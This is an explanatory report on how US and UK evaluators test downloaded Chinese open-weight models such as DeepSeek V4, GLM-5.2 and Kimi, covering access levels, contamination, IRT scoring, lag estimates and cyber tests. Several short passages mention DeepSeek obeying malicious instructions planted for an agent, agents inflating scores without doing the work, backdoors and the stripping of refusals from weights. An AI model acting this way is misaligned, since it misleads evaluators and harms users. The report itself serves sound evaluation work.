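# What Western Evaluators Learn About Chinese AI From Released Model Weights

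## Ways to test a Chinese model, and what downloaded weights add

Several Chinese companies publish their strongest AI models as files that anyone can download. Government institutes, companies and university groups in the United States and Britain test these models on their own machines, without needing the developer's help. Much of the public evidence about what Chinese AI can do, and how safe it is to use, comes from such tests.

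### Weights, open source and APIs

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts them little by little until the predictions are good, and the adjusted weights hold what the model has learned of language, facts and reasoning. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and examine how it works.

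The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls a model closed-weight when its parameters are private and users can reach it only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The usual interface to a closed model is an API, which takes queries over the internet and returns text from a model on someone else's servers, so the customer never holds the weights.

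Many developers offer both an API and downloadable weights, as Z.ai does for its GLM models. They may not release the two at the same time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Chinese companies often call these releases "open source". In ordinary software, this means anyone may read the source code, change it and rebuild the program. In AI it mostly means open weights, as People's Daily explained in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Weights are the product of training, and nobody can rebuild a model without the data and code used to train it. DeepSeek's documentation describes one training set as 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from "diverse sources".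 But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information on how the company had gathered web pages. A user who asked on DeepSeek's code site for the name of its web crawler got no reply. A tester with the weights can therefore measure what the model does but has to infer what data it learned from.

### The evaluators and the developers

The US government's evaluator is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). UK AISI, its British counterpart, has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023.

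Outside government, the research group Epoch AI compares models across countries. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Yusuf Mahmood cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Companies such as Anthropic and the security firm Irregular run their own tests, and university researchers contribute tests and methods.

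These evaluators have focused on four Chinese developers. DeepSeek set off the surge of foreign interest with its R1 model in January 2025. By that September, downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, one of which became the base for a Southeast Asian language model in Singapore. Moonshot AI, a startup, makes Kimi. In November 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the largest open model in the world. Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange.

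Open weights were part of China's AI industry from early on. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese labs hurrying to answer ChatGPT first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

### What a tester can control and observe

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of a system an auditor can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For a Chinese model, the practical options start with its phone app.

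**The consumer app.** A tester using the app controls only the words typed in and sees only the finished reply. The operator decides which version of the model answers, what standing instructions it receives and which filters screen the conversation. Testing the app shows what ordinary users encounter, but it is a poor guide to the model's abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a public product can hide what the model could do, and that query limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics.

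**The developer's API** lets a tester send thousands of queries automatically, write the model's standing instructions, connect it to tools and adjust settings such as the randomness of its word choice. Some APIs also return probabilities for the most likely next words. But the developer still receives every query and can filter the answers or replace the model without changing its name.

**A third-party host.** Cloud companies download open weights and rent out access to them. A tester who uses such a host keeps the questions away from the Chinese developer, but has to trust the host to run the right model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) stresses that the name on a hosted service is only a claim. The host may be running an older version, a cheaper substitute or a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory and money. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 services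 offering Llama models with the weights that Meta had released, and found that 11 of them deviated. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been.

*Token Arena* (2026) scores such deviations by sending 1,024 fixed prompts to a host and to the developer's own API, then comparing the probabilities each assigns to the next token. The score is F = 100 × (1 − KL/Z), where KL (the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and Z is a scaling constant. A host that scores at least 99.5 is classed as faithful, and one that scores below 95 as quantized or modified. A dishonest host could still recognize unusual test queries and send only those to the genuine model, a weakness that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to address.

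A tester who runs **downloaded weights** controls the software, settings and numerical precision, and can observe every number the model computes. CAISI works this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the GLM and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not query Z.ai's API, DeepSeek's API or any third-party host, and warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

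Self-hosting is expensive, since models of this size need racks of specialized chips. It also introduces the risk of setup mistakes, which can make a model look less able than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed 8-bit format because Z.ai appeared to serve that format to its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor a setup error had damaged the model, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics.

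**Access inside the company.** A developer can show evaluators its training data and internal test results, let them test snapshots from partway through training, or give them a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse requests. American companies grant some of this access. CAISI, for example, tested the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 using versions without the filters used in the public products. Such access can come before a release, when the findings may still change the developer's plans, but it is often brief. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days. Evaluators can study downloaded weights for as long as they like, but only after the weights are released to everyone.

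### What the weights add

The most basic benefit of downloaded weights is that the copy stays the same. A developer can update an API model overnight, so a second tester who gets a different result cannot tell whether the first tester made a mistake or the model changed. UK AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, because providers cannot alter or retire a copy that someone else holds. Several teams can therefore examine the same model. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on September 17, 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests twelve days later, and Irregular's results followed in October, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

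Independent repetition is useful because some of these testers have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists working for US dominance of international standards among CAISI's duties. Anyone who doubts their findings can download the same weights and test them.

However, anyone repeating a test needs its settings as well as the weights, because the same weights can produce different scores. CAISI's mathematics results for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower when its staff left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's report and 24 percent in a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) the same month.

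Self-hosting also keeps the test questions secret from the developer. A company could later train on questions sent to its API, and its next model would then score well from memory, a problem that evaluators call contamination. Casper and colleagues describe a more deliberate version, in which a developer who knows the test adjusts the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

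CAISI can run private tests on Chinese models without either risk. One of them, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and checks the result against hidden test cases. Including private tests can change a model's results considerably. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests, it performed like one that was eight months old. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the two suites also tested different skills.

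Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The secrecy is also incomplete, because CAISI accessed the American models through cloud APIs, and any private questions it gave them left its machines.

Third, downloaded weights let a tester study the model apart from the operator's filters. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, while system-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that an operator runs around the model. A tester using an app or API encounters both and often cannot tell which one blocked a request. A downloaded model has only the model-level safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding filters, because someone hosting the models privately would run them that way.

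Political censorship shows why the separation helps. When CAISI found DeepSeek models repeating Chinese government narratives, a filter on a Chinese server could not have been the cause, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* concluded that the pattern came from the model itself. But finding no censorship in the weights would not show that the Chinese app is uncensored, since its operator can add filters.

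Finally, weights let testers examine a model's internals, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output). Testers can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that break a safeguard instead of guessing, and activations to look for signs of what the model represents. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further to bring out abilities it does not ordinarily display. Casper and colleagues say all of these techniques are impossible with black-box access, and they report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger switches on.

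CAISI made little use of this freedom when it assessed GLM-5.2. It left the model's trained refusals in place and tried to get around them only with prompts. CAISI acknowledged that people with the weights can remove the refusals, and that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Two reasons for testing

Governments test Chinese models partly to learn whether their own citizens and companies can use them safely, and partly to learn what a rival country can do. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI both jobs as part of the same evaluations. The center was to look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI in the American economy, and to assess the abilities of adversary systems and the state of international competition. NIST's current description of the center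 lists the two jobs as separate tasks.

A business deciding whether to use GLM needs a different test from an analyst estimating Chinese capability. The business needs to know how the model behaves with ordinary settings and its usual refusals. The analyst wants to know the most the model can do with the best prompts, a large computing budget and no refusals. Even that result is only a lower bound on Chinese capability, because the developer may have stronger unreleased models. UK AISI acknowledges that its setup probably slightly understates the maximum ability of open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

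A single report often covers both ordinary use and maximum ability. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which suits an assessment of ordinary use, although a state with plenty of chips could run the full-precision model. In the same report, CAISI switched off the American models' filters for its capability tests, which suits a comparison of maximum ability, and switched them back on to test safeguards.

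The two questions are easy to confuse in public statements. When CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation appeared in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek trailed far behind American AI, and that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". NIST's announcement did include evidence of danger, such as DeepSeek's readiness to obey malicious instructions planted where an agent would encounter them. But the lag in capability was not part of that evidence, since a model can be safe or unsafe for the work a company gives it whether or not it is at the frontier.

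## Government tests of overall capability

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four assessments of the leading Chinese models' overall capability. Each time, it ran Chinese and American models on the same benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. At first it compared the models test by test. In its 2026 reports it also combined each model's results into one number, which it used to estimate how many months the Chinese models trailed the American ones.

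### The four assessments

CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. According to NIST, CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average across 13 tests.

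Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems reported in public software projects, Kimi scored 56.2 percent, V3.1 54.8 percent and Opus 4 66.7 percent. On graduate-level science questions, Kimi scored 83.8 percent, ahead of Opus 4 (78.8 percent) but behind GPT-5 (86.9 percent).

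CAISI published these scores without error bars, so readers cannot tell whether small differences, such as the one between Kimi and V3.1 on SWE-bench, are due to chance. Some tests were also too easy to show much difference between the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, all seven models scored between 85.5 and 90.2 percent, including the ten-month-old R1.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. But on ARC-AGI-2, the test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46 percent, compared with 63 percent for Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 was now cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model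 of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the model. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The table gives CAISI's scores outside cybersecurity, in percent, for GLM-5.2, V4 and two of the strongest American models. The margins are standard errors, which estimate how much a score might change by chance if the test used different tasks of the same kind.

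| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
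| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

As a rule of thumb, chance can explain a difference of up to about twice the combined standard error of the two scores. By that rule, GLM-5.2 and V4 are indistinguishable on all seven tests. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ reliably only on the two software tests, and the SWE-bench difference barely exceeds the threshold. The mathematics tests have become so easy for these models that the scores give almost no evidence of which is ahead. The evidence for an overall gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models therefore comes mostly from software and cyber tasks.

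By early December 2026, CAISI had not published an overall score for any newer Chinese model. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The most recent model assessment on NIST's list of CAISI publications is the September assessment of GLM-5.3, which was also about cyber abilities. The list has no entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

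### How test results become one score

CAISI measures ability with a method based on Item Response Theory (IRT), which was developed for human exams and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A plain average of benchmark scores would be a poor measure because evaluators replace tests as models master them, so models from different years have often taken different tests. An average also treats a point gained on an easy test the same as a point gained on a hard one.

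In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The probability of success approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of solving a task, or the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). If models A and B attempt the same task, A's odds divided by B's odds equal e^(θA − θB). The difficulty cancels out, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

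CAISI fits the formula to a large table of results, choosing the abilities and difficulties that best match the successes and failures. For the V4 report, the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The models do not all need results on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough to link them. The method can also estimate a score from partial results. CAISI had V4's results for only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cyber benchmark, so it used IRT to estimate V4's score on the whole set.

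CAISI presents the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings. A lead of D points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(D/400), so a 400-point lead multiplies them by 10 and a 200-point lead by a little over 3. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

In the V4 report, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and V4 scored 800 ± 28, where the margins give 95 percent confidence intervals. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which would put that success rate between 92 and 95 percent.

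How far a 460-point difference separates the two models' success rates depends on the difficulty of the task. Where V4 succeeds 10 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 61 percent, a gap of 51 percentage points. Where V4 succeeds 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99 percent of the time, a gap of 9 percentage points. Two models can therefore look almost equal on a test where both score near 100 percent and far apart on a difficult one.

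Giving each model a single ability also hides its particular strengths. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in the same report, so according to the formula it should have about three times V4's odds of solving any task. Yet V4 scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. The overall score is a kind of average, so it depends on which tests CAISI included and how it weighted them. CAISI divided nine tests into five areas and gave equal weight to each area, and to each test within an area, so an area with one test counts as much as an area with three. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, two of the tests on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 most, were each the only test in their area. More weight on mathematics would have brought V4 closer to the American models.

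### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI estimates a lag by finding an American model with about the same score and counting the time between the two releases. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, about eight months before CAISI tested V4. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, matched GPT-5.2, which was released on December 11, 2025. CAISI did not state a lag in months for GLM-5.2, but the same calculation gives about six.

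CAISI also plots the scores against release dates and draws a trend line for each country. For the GLM-5.2 report, it used only frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. It started the lines at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning. The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical lag. It was also roughly eight months in the V4 report.

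Chance variation in the test results adds little error to the estimated lag compared with the choice of tests. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, gives DeepSeek R1 a score of about 150 in January 2025, read off CAISI's chart. V4 reached 800 some 15 months later, so the best Chinese score had risen by about 43 points a month. At that rough rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points is equivalent to less than a month of progress.

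At 43 points a month, Chinese developers would need almost 11 months to gain the 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5, which is longer than the eight-month lag. The two figures would match if both countries had advanced at the same steady pace. Tomwong001 found the two trend lines about equally steep, so the difference may mean that GPT-5.5 was an unusually large step forward.

A comparison on release day also shows China's lag at its smallest, because the lag then grows by a month every month until a stronger Chinese model comes out.

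The eight-month lag for V4 and the six-month lag for GLM-5.2 come from different sets of tests, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese developers were catching up in the spring of 2026. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and included a new cyber test, ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 may have gained some ground in cybersecurity, but its other scores were indistinguishable from V4's. V4 might also have come out closer to the American models if CAISI had assessed it with the July tests.

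### Checking the self-hosted copy

CAISI hosted only the Chinese models itself, so a mistake in its setup would lower their scores and leave the American ones unchanged.

To reduce this risk, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings for both V4 and GLM-5.2, including the system prompt, the randomness of word choice and the maximum amount of reasoning. It ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format called FP8, which needs about half the memory of the original 16-bit version but might perform slightly worse.

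The main safeguard was to reproduce the developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond for both models, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest for GLM-5.2. A badly corrupted model or wrongly formatted prompt would have lowered these scores noticeably.

Both tests could still have missed smaller faults. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of that size would look like chance. Both tests also consist of self-contained questions with short answers, while SWE-bench and PortBench require a model to use software tools over many steps. A fault in how the server handled tool use or very long texts might not affect answers to short questions. CAISI did not report reproducing any of Z.ai's coding scores, although the software tests contributed much of the measured gap.

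### Public and private tests

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by about 36 points on PortBench, or at least 26 allowing for chance.

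One possible reason is contamination. The SWE-bench tasks come from 12 popular open-source projects, including Django and matplotlib, so a model may have seen the problems and their solutions during training, which could not have happened with PortBench.

*The best Chinese LLMs offer*, an essay by Gavin Leech, suggests that Chinese models may generalize less well to unseen tasks. It gives the example of Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01, which did worse on fresh data. Leech also points out that models have now been trained on so much of the world's digitized text that a benchmark score no longer predicts how they will do on new questions.

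Another explanation is that the two tests measure different abilities. SWE-bench requires models to fix a reported issue in an existing program, while PortBench requires them to write a new version of a whole program. CAISI also allowed models twice as much text on PortBench. A model may be good at small repairs and still do poorly on longer projects. American models' scores help distinguish between the two explanations. The table combines results from CAISI's reports on V4 and GLM-5.2.

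| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as GLM-5.2 and V4 on both tests, so doing well on the public test and poorly on the private one is not unique to Chinese models. The ranking of American models also changes between the two tests. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench but trailed it by 17 on PortBench. A large gap can appear on a public test too, as when V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

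These comparisons suggest that the difference in tasks explains much of the gap on PortBench. They do not rule out contamination, which could have raised GPT-5.4 mini's public score as well. SPAR (2026) compared AI labs' published scores with independent results for the same models. The labs' own scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. This is only indirect evidence about contamination, because a lab can raise its scores by choosing favorable settings as well as by training on test questions.

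A better experiment would use the same type of task throughout and vary only whether the models could have seen the problems during training. Evaluators could, for instance, write new SWE-bench problems about bugs discovered after a model's training ended. NIST is building up more unpublished material. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

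Even when tasks are kept secret, an AI agent may inflate its score by finding a way to get credit without doing the work. CAISI has published lessons from using AI tools to search records of test runs for such cheating.

The shortage of unpublished tests became more of a problem with Kimi K3, which has no overall CAISI score. Moonshot launched it in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 observed that K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, would mean it had caught up with the American frontier. Scaling01 doubted this and argued for a closer look at what the benchmarks measure. A private test would have helped show whether K3 had caught up.

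### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI is part of a government that openly wants American AI to win. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented its first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter wrote that the V4 results could mean the model was tuned to public benchmarks or, less charitably, that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that an evaluator can tilt a comparison just by being slower to notice bugs that hurt certain models, and would not be surprised if a Chinese evaluator reached the opposite conclusion.

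Some of CAISI's findings favor Chinese developers. CAISI reported that V4 was usually cheaper than a comparable American model, and that Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 each advanced the open-weight frontier. Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat its public tests on the same weights. CAISI's staff might still look for a setup error when an American model does worse than expected, but accept a bad result from a Chinese one. An outsider would need the records of individual test runs to check this.

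CAISI's choice of benchmarks is also disputed. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing V4's results, which would rule out picking the ones that made V4 look worst. The original selection could still be biased. If CAISI favors long software and cyber tasks because they matter for national security, its overall score will favor models that are good at them. Its published margins of error do not reflect how much the scores would change with other benchmarks. In a separate publication, NIST itself warned that common ways of analyzing benchmark results rely on unstated assumptions and can fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

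Outsiders cannot check PortBench. CAISI said in the V4 report that it planned to publish a detailed description of the test, which would let others judge whether it measures programming ability fairly and build a similar test.

CAISI also limits how many tokens a model may use on each task. It counts output tokens at full weight, new input tokens at 23 percent, and total input tokens at 2 percent. The limit is 500,000 weighted tokens for a SWE-bench task and a million for a PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond task. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, and rereading earlier text at every step brings its total input to 10 million. It has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, slightly over the SWE-bench limit.

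CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the budget, the instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. It applies the same limits to every model, which makes the comparison consistent but may disadvantage a model that reaches good answers by reasoning at length. The limits also don't account for price, although a customer who pays less per token can afford to let a model work longer. CAISI did not report how V4 or GLM-5.2 would have done with larger budgets, so its scores are better evidence of the models' performance under fixed conditions than of their maximum capability.

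### Epoch AI's estimates of the gap

Estimates from outside government offer a check on CAISI's results. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Using the index with data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's estimates of eight months for V4 and about six for GLM-5.2 are close to that average.

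In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported a shorter lag between open-weight and closed models from any country. The best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. This is an imperfect guide to the gap between China and the United States because American companies also release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

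Four months is still only half the eight-month lag that CAISI had reported earlier the same month, but the underlying scores disagree less than the lags do. In the data published with the open-weight comparison, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Epoch AI therefore placed a leading Chinese model of that spring slightly above GPT-5, much as CAISI placed V4 near GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if measured from GPT-5, but five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Evaluators who agree about the models' abilities can thus report lags that differ by months if they use different rules for deciding which models match.

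The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlapped with its interval for GPT-5.5 (155.4 to 165.8). SPAR compared three measures of the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers and found that the longest estimate was nearly five times the shortest.

Some estimates express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to compare with a lag in months, because percentage gaps shrink when models approach the top of a test. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, about 4 percent below GPT-5.5's 95.5 percent, but it gave almost twice as many wrong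 answers.

All these estimates also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index in the spring of 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

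## Cyber tests of the same model by several evaluators

Cybersecurity is the best example of several evaluators testing the same Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI both published results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and at least five outside organizations tested GLM-5.3 after Z.ai launched it in August. Since the released weights don't change, any differences between results for the same model should come mostly from how the testers ran and scored it.

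### UK AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A technically minded person with little security experience could solve 18 of them. Another 25 required one to three years of experience in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

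GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest cyber models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. It used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In UK AISI's earlier tests on a 32-step network, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to Digital Today. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs.

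UK AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. It had estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

V4 Pro's result on the network doesn't fit the new range. It didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even at release, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must have been more than seven months. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

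A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. UK AISI also tracks the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. If the frontier doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind trails in task length by a factor of 2^(L/D). The old lag of 6 to 10 months, with a doubling time of eight months, gives a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. The new lag of 4 to 7 months, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, gives 1.8 to 2.8. On this rough calculation, the open-weight models had not caught up in ability, because the frontier was moving faster.

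GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were much cheaper to run, though. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

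UK AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 71 runs with V4 Pro. The extra runs would help only if V4 Pro occasionally got past the hard steps.

### CAISI's cyber results for GLM-5.2

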